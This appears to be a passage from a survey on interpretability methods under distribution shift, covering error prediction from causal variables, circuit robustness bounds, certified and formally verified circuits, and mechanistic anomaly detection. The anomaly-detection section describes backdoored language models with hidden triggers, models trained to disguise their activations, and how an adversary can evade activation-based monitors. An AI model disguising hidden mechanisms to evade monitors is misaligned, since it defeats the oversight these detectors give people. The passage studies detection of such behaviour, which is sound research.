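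2. Save the part of the activation that holds the position.
3. Take an English prompt that the model answers correctly, such as one in which Anna and Tom are working and Anna gives something away. The answer is "Tom", so its position is "second".
4. Copy the saved part into the run on the English prompt. If it really encodes "first", the model should now answer "Anna".
5. Repeat this with other English prompts. The score is the share of runs that give the expected name, or the average probability of that name.

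A high score means the Chinese prompt produced a clear value that works in other contexts, so the researcher predicts that the original answer was right. In step 1, Huang and colleagues also allow the expected position to come from the prompt rather than the model's answer. But anyone who can work out the position from the prompt already knows the right name, so the prediction is useful only when the position comes from the answer.

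Value probing is an alternative that takes less compute. The researcher trains a linear classifier on examples the model answered correctly, to read the variable's value from the same directions. On a new input, the score is the classifier's confidence. If the classifier gives "first" a probability of 0.98, the researcher predicts that the model's answer is right, while a probability of 0.55 suggests that the model hasn't clearly computed the variable.

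Huang and colleagues tested both methods on five tasks, mainly with Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They chose shifts that lowered the model's accuracy without changing the task:

| Task | Shifts | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | Chinese names; reworded prompt | 98% | 83%; 71% |
| Price range | Different currency sign; typos | 96% | 91%; 80% |
| Country of a city | Different language; different worked examples | 90% | 86%; 78% |
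| Exam questions (MMLU) | "Alfa" and "Bravo" instead of A and B; an added option claiming that A is correct | 65% | 60%; 55% |
| Obeying an instruction to feign ignorance of Harry Potter | Longer passage; reworded prompt | 97% | 96%; 92% |

The comparison included two established methods: confidence scores, which use the probability the model gave its own answer, and correctness probes, which are classifiers trained on the model's activations for right and wrong answers. Counterfactual simulation did best on eight of the ten shifts and raised the average AUROC by 13.84% over earlier baselines.

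With Chinese names, for example, its AUROC was 0.997, compared with 0.767 for the better of the confidence scores. A correctness probe on the prompt's last token fell to 0.607, from 0.822 on the original prompts. Confidence scores did better on the longer Harry Potter passages, at 0.931 compared with 0.860.

Part of the gain seems to come from where the probe is placed. On Chinese names, moving the same kind of correctness probe to the location of the position variable raised its AUROC from 0.607 to 0.806. On the reworded indirect object prompts, however, a probe on activations outside the causal variables did better (0.749) than one on the position variable (0.665).

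### A follow-up on computer programs

Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026), in *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, applied the methods to two newer models. Each model writes a program and then answers "Yes" or "No" when asked whether the program is correct. The task is to predict whether that answer is right. They fitted each method on one programming language and tested it on another.

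For Qwen3-Coder-30B, value probing had an average AUROC of 0.728 in the new languages, compared with 0.668 for an ordinary probe and 0.643 for confidence. It beat whichever of those two was better on each language pair by an average of 0.042, which was statistically significant. Counterfactual simulation had the same average AUROC as value probing, but its results varied more with how the researchers split the problems. For gpt-oss-20b, neither value probing nor counterfactual simulation was significantly ahead. No method transferred reliably between a benchmark of programming puzzles and one of practical tasks.

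For Qwen, random sets of the same number of directions had AUROCs of 0.48 to 0.61, so the gain depends on the learned directions and not just on their small number. But when the researchers compared only programs written for the same problem, value probing and the ordinary probe both had AUROCs of around 0.62. Value probing's advantage therefore came mostly from recognising problems on which the model's verdicts are unreliable, rather than from picking out the bad verdicts within a problem.

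### Does a correct answer mean that the known mechanism produced it?

Counterfactual simulation rests on the assumption that a model which is consistently right uses a systematic solution, and that departures from the solution go with errors. Either part can fail on a particular input:

| | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Known mechanism used | As assumed | The mechanism works on a mistaken belief |
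| Known mechanism not used | A shortcut, another method or luck | As assumed |

In the price task, the model might give a right answer without using the full mechanism. Huang and colleagues observe that if an item fails the check against the lower price, the model might skip the check against the upper one. It would then correctly answer "no" without computing Q.

The researchers know how the model selects an option in an exam question, but not how it works out the answer in abstract algebra or international law. If the model arrives at a wrong answer, it can still select the matching letter through the usual mechanism. This probably explains why the causal methods had no advantage over confidence scores on the original exam questions.

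*Measuring Mechanistic Uncertainty in Large Language Models via Causal Robustness* (2026) measures how well a model's answers withstand small interventions on its internals. On average, right answers are more robust than wrong ones. But on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, wrong answers are fairly robust too.

A variable with a high interchange score may still predict correctness poorly. Huang and colleagues found that variables with higher interchange scores generally predict correctness better, but some directions in early layers had nearly perfect scores and predicted it poorly. They suggest that the model computes these variables easily whether or not its final answer is right. In gpt-oss-20b, Campos and colleagues found layers where the swaps worked at least 91% of the time, yet value probing had an AUROC of only 0.52 to 0.58. The directions controlled the verdict,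 but their values can be much the same whether a confident "Yes" is right or wrong.

A good AUROC also doesn't confirm the assumption for individual inputs. Suppose a perfect test for the known mechanism finds it behind 90 of 100 right answers and 20 of 100 wrong ones. Using the test's result to predict correctness gives an AUROC of 0.85, even though 30 of the 200 answers break the assumption (10 right answers without the mechanism and 20 wrong answers with it).

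### Why the two main results are compatible

Friedman and colleagues found that explanations become less faithful on new inputs, while Huang and colleagues found that explanations help predict errors on them. One reason both can be true is that the two studies use explanations differently. A simplified model has to reproduce the original model's behaviour on every input, so any departure from the simplified mechanism is a flaw in the simplified model. Counterfactual simulation uses such departures to predict errors. For example, if the position variable no longer works on a Chinese prompt, the model's answer is less trustworthy.

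The studies also keep different parts of the model. Projection keeps the directions that account for most of the vectors' size and discards the rest. Distributed alignment search chooses directions by their effect on the output, and its interventions leave the other directions in place. The shifts also differ, because deeper nesting makes the task larger and a new currency sign does not.

### Did the output arise in the usual way?

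Counterfactual simulation requires a known mechanism, which researchers have for only a few tasks. Mechanistic anomaly detection, which Christiano and Xu proposed in 2022, doesn't require one. Researchers collect trusted examples of normal behaviour, then check whether the model's output on each new input came from the same kind of internal process. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) points out that this may work without a deep description of any mechanism, but that researchers still need a way to separate one mechanism from another. Current dictionary methods show which latents are active but don't identify the active mechanisms.

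A simple detector measures how far the activations are from those on the trusted examples. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) fits a bell-shaped distribution to the outputs of probes on every layer, and uses the Mahalanobis distance as its score:

d = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ))

Here x is the list of probe outputs for the new input, and μ and Σ are the average and covariance matrix of the outputs on trusted examples. A deviation of a given size produces a larger distance in directions where trusted examples vary less. If two uncorrelated outputs have variances of 4 and 1, a deviation of 4 gives a distance of 2 in the first and 4 in the second.

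Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tested many such detectors. They trained models to answer correctly when the prompt contained a name like Alice, and to use a faulty rule of thumb when it contained a name like Bob. The trusted examples were easy questions with Alice-like names. The detectors then had to distinguish Alice-like prompts from Bob-like ones on hard questions with new names.

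One detector, which could also use unlabelled test data, averaged an AUROC of 0.936 on Mistral 7B and 0.791 on Llama 3.1 8B. On Mistral, it did almost as well (0.926) when both groups gave the same answer, so it wasn't just detecting wrong answers. No detector worked for every model and task. On Llama, average scores on non-arithmetic tasks were below 0.8, and many were close to chance.

In an earlier version of the data, every normal prompt used the name "Alice" and every anomalous one used "Bob", so a detector could succeed by recognising the name. When Johnston and colleagues used 16 names for each kind of prompt, detection became harder on most tasks.

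An adversary can also evade detectors that rely on activations, by making harmful behaviour produce normal-looking activations. Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) avoid activations altogether in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*. They make many small random changes to the model's weights and record how each change affects the loss on the trusted examples and on the model's own answer to the new input. If the model uses the same mechanism for the new input as for the trusted examples, the losses should rise and fall together.

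Suppose three changes to an image classifier give losses of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.2 on a trusted picture of an aeroplane. If the same changes give losses of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.4 on a new picture, the two sets of losses have a correlation of 1, which suggests that the model used the same mechanism for both pictures. If they give 0.3, 0.3 and 0.6 instead, the correlation is 0, and the model may have labelled the new picture "aeroplane" for another reason. By default, the detector averages a new input's correlations with all the trusted examples and flags the input if the average is low.

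Keenan and colleagues tested this mainly on backdoors, in which an attacker trains a model to give a chosen output whenever a hidden trigger appears. In language models, the AUROC was at least 0.98 for every type of backdoor tested, including in models trained to disguise their activations. Their theoretical explanation is that a hidden mechanism must depend on weight changes that barely affect normal behaviour, because otherwise ordinary tests would reveal it. This argument applies less clearly to mechanisms that nobody planted and that share most of their weights with normal behaviour.

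There is preliminary evidence that the method also detects unfamiliar images, so an alarm may mean only that the input is unusual, as with a badly fitting dictionary. A wrong answer that comes from the usual mechanism should not raise an alarm.

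## Worst-case inputs and stability guarantees

An explanation can predict a model's behaviour on most inputs and still fail badly on a few. An average score can hide failures in two ways. If the failures are rare, the many good scores outweigh them. If a circuit overshoots on some inputs and undershoots on others, the errors cancel out. A circuit with a faithfulness of 1.8 on half the prompts and 0.2 on the rest averages 1, although it never matches the model.

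When Miller and colleagues retested the indirect object circuit, the middle half of its scores on individual prompts spanned up to 50 percentage points. They argue that a good circuit's scores should vary little from prompt to prompt, and they ask researchers to report the worst case as well as the average. The worst case matters most when there is an attacker, or when training rewards a model for passing a check, because both tend to find the inputs on which the check fails.

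### Three circuits and a million pairs of prompts

An early search for such inputs came from uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*. They tested three published circuits, all in small models:

- Indirect object: the circuit that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small.
- Greater-than: GPT-2 small reads "The war lasted from the year 1732 to 17" and should continue with a number above 32.
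- Docstring: a four-layer model without MLPs reads a Python function with a half-written description, and should name the next parameter to describe.

For each task, they combined 1,000 prompts with 1,000 replacement prompts, which gives a million pairs. They ran the circuit on the prompt and took the values for all connections outside the circuit from the replacement prompt. They then measured how far the circuit's predictions were from the full model's, using the KL divergence:

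D = Σ p(w) ln(p(w) / q(w)), summed over all tokens w

Here p(w) is the probability that the model gives to token w, and q(w) is the circuit's. D is 0 if the two agree completely. If the model is certain of one token, a D of 5.15 means the circuit gives that token a probability of 0.6%, and a D of 14.64 means it gives a probability of less than one in two million.

| Divergence | Indirect object | Docstring | Greater-than |
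|---|---|---|---|
| Any replacement prompt: mean | 5.15 | 3.91 | 2.09 |
| Any replacement prompt: 99th percentile | 9.25 | 8.03 | 4.23 |
| Any replacement prompt: maximum | 14.64 | 12.07 | 5.31 |
| Matched replacement prompt: mean | 0.59 | 1.38 | 0.08 |
| Matched replacement prompt: 99th percentile | 2.49 | 4.57 | 0.33 |
| Matched replacement prompt: maximum | 8.83 | 9.97 | 0.60 |

The prompts on which the indirect object circuit failed look ordinary. In the worst one, Tiffany and Sean go to the house and Sean gives a basketball to someone. The model predicts "Tiffany", while the circuit predicts "them". Six of the ten worst pairs involved a kiss or a necklace. Ten examples can suggest a pattern by chance, so the researchers also grouped all the prompts by object, and the circuit again did especially badly on the romantic ones. The researchers suggest that some parts of the model outside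 the circuit are inactive in most contexts but become active in romantic ones. The other four of the ten worst pairs involved a basketball, so romance can't explain all the failures.

The matched rows use replacement prompts like those in the original studies, which kept the prompt's object and place for the indirect object task. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso argue that freer mixing is justified because the published explanation of the circuit doesn't depend on objects or places. But matching cuts the mean divergence from 5.15 to 0.59, so most of it comes from mismatched replacement values. The matched maximum is better evidence against the circuit. It lies 15 standard deviations above the mean, and in all ten of the worst matched pairs listed, the circuit's top answer was the name of the giver, which is the mistake the circuit is supposed to prevent.

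The greater-than circuit was more robust, and its top answer matched the model's even in its ten worst pairs. Its worst cases were also predictable. If the first year ends in 94, only the numbers from 95 to 99 can follow, but the replacement years all ended in 01, which allows any number from 02 to 99. If the model spread its probability evenly over the five valid numbers and the circuit spread its probability evenly over all 98, the divergence would be ln(98/5), or about 3.0.

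For the docstring circuit, seven of the ten worst pairs used the same replacement prompt, a function with a parameter called "file". In all seven, the circuit output "file", which did not appear in the original prompt. Information that matters for this task must therefore travel through connections the circuit leaves out.

### How much a sample can rule out

A sample of inputs can give an upper bound on a high percentile of the divergence, but not on its maximum, because an input outside the sample could be worse. uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso calculate that 1,049 independent samples are enough to find, with 95% confidence, a value that the divergence stays below on at least 99% of inputs. Their calculation uses a margin of 0.005, so the value is the 99.5th percentile of the sample, which is the sixth-highest divergence.

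About ten of the 1,049 samples should come from the worst 1% of inputs. The sixth-highest value is too low only if five or fewer do, and the chance of that is 5%. In general, for the percentile p, a margin ε and n samples,

Pr(the bound is high enough) = F(⌈(p + ε)n⌉ − 1; n, p)

where F(k; n, p) is the probability of at most k successes in n trials that each succeed with probability p. The formula works for any numerical score, so it also applies to the errors of a probe or a latent. It does require independent samples. The million pairs reuse the same 1,000 prompts, so the researchers count them cautiously as 1,000 samples, which gives 93% confidence instead of 95%.

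Up to 1% of inputs can be worse than the bound by any amount, and covering rarer failures takes many samples. Bounding the 99.9th percentile with 99.9% confidence, for example, requires 31,236 at a margin of 0.0005. More importantly, the bound holds only for the distribution that the samples came from. The indirect object prompts contained just eight objects, and more samples with those eight wouldn't show how the circuit handles any other object. The researchers wonder what the circuit would do if Mary were secretly planning to give someone an atomic bomb.

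To get a bound for shifted data, researchers can sample that data directly. They don't need labels, because they compare the circuit's output with the full model's. For example, a researcher could run 1,049 real customer emails through both, bound the 99th percentile of the difference between their outputs, and read the emails where the outputs differ most. If customers later write about something else, the bound no longer applies.

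### Circuits that survive edits to the discovery data

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, take a different approach. They ask whether a circuit would have come out the same if the discovery data had been slightly different. Their method works with any discovery procedure:

1. Delete each example from the discovery data with probability p_del.
2. Run the discovery procedure on the examples that remain.
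3. Repeat this many times with new random deletions (1,000 times in their experiments).
4. For each component, which may be a neuron or a connection, calculate the share of runs that selected it.
5. Include the component if its share is above a threshold τ, exclude it if the share is below 1 − τ, and otherwise abstain. The final circuit contains only the included components.

The shares are estimates, so the last step uses a statistical test that accounts for the thousands of components. For images, the researchers stored each image's scores and reused them, so 1,000 runs took only 2.4 times as long as one.

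Adding, removing or swapping one example counts as one edit to the discovery data. The guarantee covers any combination of up to r edits, where

r = ⌊ln(1.5 − τ) / ln p_del⌋

With τ = 0.9 and p_del = 0.9, this is ln 0.6 / ln 0.9 = 4.85, which rounds down to 4.

*RS-Del* (2023) developed the formula to protect malware detectors against small changes to a file. For example, suppose someone swaps four examples. The chance that random deletion removes all four is 0.9⁴, or 65.6%, and in those runs the discovery procedure runs on the same data as it would have without the swap. At most 10% of the original runs failed to select the component, so at least 65.6% − 10% = 55.6% of the runs on the new data, a majority, still select it. With five swaps, the figure is 59.0% − 10% = 49.0%, and a majority is no longer guaranteed.

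The proof shows only that each included component is still selected in a majority of runs, which is weaker than Anani and colleagues' claim that the certified circuit stays the same. A component can keep its majority and still fall below the threshold for inclusion. Suppose 90.5% of runs select a component, and someone adds an example that prevents its selection whenever the example is present. The new example remains after deletion in 10% of runs, so the component's share falls to about 81%. With a threshold of 0.9, the method would then abstain and leave the component out. The proof does rule out the method confidently excluding a component that it had included.

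### Better accuracy on shifted data

The researchers also tested their circuits on shifted data, where the proof does not apply. They found circuits in the image classifier ResNet-101 using 50 photographs from each of 100 classes in ImageNet, a large labelled collection. They set everything outside a class's circuit to zero and counted how many images of that class the circuit still classified correctly.

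| Test images | Full model | Ordinary circuit | Certified circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery data | 78% | 83% | 95% |
| Blurred photographs | 57% | 72% | 92% |
| Unusual settings, poses and weather | 20% | 73% | 93% |
| Photographs chosen to fool classifiers | 7% | 60% | 94% |

The certified circuits were also 15% to 52% smaller. The researchers then tested circuits in GPT-2 small on three tasks, with distracting text added to the prompts. On the hardest, a version of the indirect object task, the full model answered 79 of 100 prompts correctly, the ordinary circuit 85 and the certified circuit 91. On the other two tasks, both kinds of circuit were at least 99% accurate. On the greater-than task, the certified circuit needed 0.8% of the model's connections, compared with 4% for the ordinary one.

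None of these gains follows from the guarantee. The image circuits had a radius of 1, so the proof covers a change to only one of the 50 photographs, whereas a shifted test set replaces all of them. The language circuits had radii of 8 to 59, for discovery sets of 100 prompts. But a radius of 59 required deleting each prompt with probability 0.99, so each run of the discovery procedure used an average of one prompt.

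It's also doubtful that the gains make the circuits better explanations. On the photographs chosen to fool classifiers, the model is right 7% of the time and the certified circuit 94% of the time, so the circuit does not describe what the model does with these images. The test is also lenient because it uses only images of the circuit's own class, so a crocodile circuit that called every picture a crocodile would score 100%. Certified circuits scored 98% on another image set, whose objects belong to none of the model's categories, and that score is hard to interpret as recognition.

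The gains from certification depended on the setup. On a vision transformer, certified and ordinary circuits differed by at most about two percentage points. When the researchers ranked the neurons in ResNet-101 by a different method, certification raised accuracy on the fooling photographs only from 24% to 28%. They also reported each circuit at the size that scored best on the test set. For the language tasks, they chose τ and p_del by test accuracy too, which gave the certified circuits an advantage over the ordinary ones.

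There is some direct evidence that abstention removes accidental patterns. For the class "digital watch", the neurons the method abstained on mainly responded to things like hands and wrists, while those it included responded to watch faces. But a vote can remove only patterns that vary between runs. If every photograph of a digital watch had shown a wrist, the wrist neurons would probably have been selected almost every time, and the method would have certified them.

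### Proving that a fixed circuit matches its model

Certification of this kind concerns how researchers find a circuit. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, instead prove that a finished circuit agrees with its model on every input in a region, including inputs that nobody has tested. The region consists of all images within a small distance of some chosen examples. The circuit passes if

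‖f_C(z) − f_G(z)‖ ≤ δ for every image z in the region

where f_C(z) and f_G(z) are the outputs of the circuit and the full model, and δ is the tolerance.

To check this, the researchers join the model and a copy of the circuit into one network with a shared input. A program called a verifier then calculates limits on how far the two outputs can differ anywhere in the region. To find a circuit, they start from the full model and try removing one component at a time, keeping each removal only if the verifier can still prove that the outputs stay within the tolerance.

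For comparison, they ran the same search but replaced the proof with a check on sampled images, then tested whether the resulting circuits held throughout the region.

| Images | Sampled circuits that hold | Average size, sampled and proved | Average time for a proved circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 46.5% | 16.5 and 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 19.2% | 12.6 and 15.8 | 10 minutes |
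| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 27.6% | 28.9 and 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| Runway images (TaxiNet) | 9.5% | 5.8 and 6.8 | 3 minutes |

All the proved circuits hold, because the search accepts only circuits that do. The failure rate of the sampled circuits is more informative, since a few more components would have prevented the failures. Hadad and colleagues also let the replacement values be anything the ablated components could produce on images in the region. Under this test, only 33% to 63% of the circuits found using zeros or averages as replacement values stayed within the tolerance. This matters for shifted data, where replacement values taken from the discovery data may no longer be typical.

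The proofs cover only small, continuous changes to an input, which is far less than a change of topic or setting. A new photograph of the same traffic sign can differ from the old one in almost every pixel, which puts it well outside the region the proofs cover. Swapping one word for another in a prompt isn't a small continuous change either. Verifiers also can't yet handle large models, and all the networks in this study were small image models.

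### When faithfulness prefers the worse circuit

A circuit can be stable and still be a poor choice if the score used to select it is misleading. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* measured how often this happens with circuits from automated discovery. Its researchers ran four discovery methods 30 times each on four tasks, including the three that uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso studied, and compared circuits of equal size. They measured faithfulness by KL divergence on 100 prompts. On another 100 prompts from the same task, they counted how often a circuit gave the same answer as the full model. (For greater-than, they counted valid answers instead.)

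When replacement values were taken from other prompts, the circuit with the higher faithfulness score did worse on the new prompts in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the discovery method. When the replacement values were zeros, this happened in 37.6% to 44.1% of pairs.

Some of these reversals may be noise. When the replacement values came from other prompts, the circuit with the better faithfulness score in a reversed pair was worse by only one or two percentage points on average, or one or two prompts in a hundred. The two measures also needn't agree exactly, since one compares whole probability distributions and the other compares only the top answer. But noise can't explain the largest cases. When the researchers made circuits by swapping components in and out of the published greater-than circuit, and used zeros as replacements, the circuit with the better faithfulness score was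 worse in 53.4% of pairs, by an average of 25.5 percentage points.

To test whether the unnatural inputs that ablation creates cause these wrong rankings, the researchers took 100 pairs of circuits that faithfulness had ranked wrongly on both sets of prompts. They restored the intact model's values on some of the connections outside the circuits, trying up to 50 selections per pair. In 96 pairs, this made faithfulness rank the better circuit higher on both sets of prompts. In 60 pairs, restoring about 5% of the groups of connections was enough. The researchers present this as a diagnosis rather than a better score, because the restored values may supply information that the circuit could not compute on its own.

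Voting over random deletions would not fix this problem, because a component that the discovery procedure wrongly selects on nearly every subset of the data would still get nearly every vote.

### Inputs that no guarantee covers

| Method | What may change | What the guarantee says |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling bound | The input, within the distribution sampled | At a chosen confidence, at most 1% of inputs diverge by more than the bound |
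| Certified Circuits | A few of the discovery examples | Most runs would still select each included component |
| Verification | The input, by a small distance | The circuit's output stays within δ of the model's |

No method yet guarantees that an explanation found on one kind of input holds on another. The sampling bound comes closest, but it requires collecting the new inputs first. The guarantee in Certified Circuits covers the list of components but not what they do. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that circuits with different connections can carry out the same computation, so a change in a circuit under edits may be harmless. A more serious problem is that a stable list of components can still leave out something that only new inputs require.

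A guarantee also needs a precise description of the inputs it covers, and "a new kind of input" is too vague. If a researcher can list all the shifted inputs, they can test each one and need no special method. For example, a template filled with two different names from a list of 100, one of 8 objects and one of 10 places produces 792,000 prompts, few enough to run them all through GPT-2 small. But nobody can list all the conversations that a deployed model will have.
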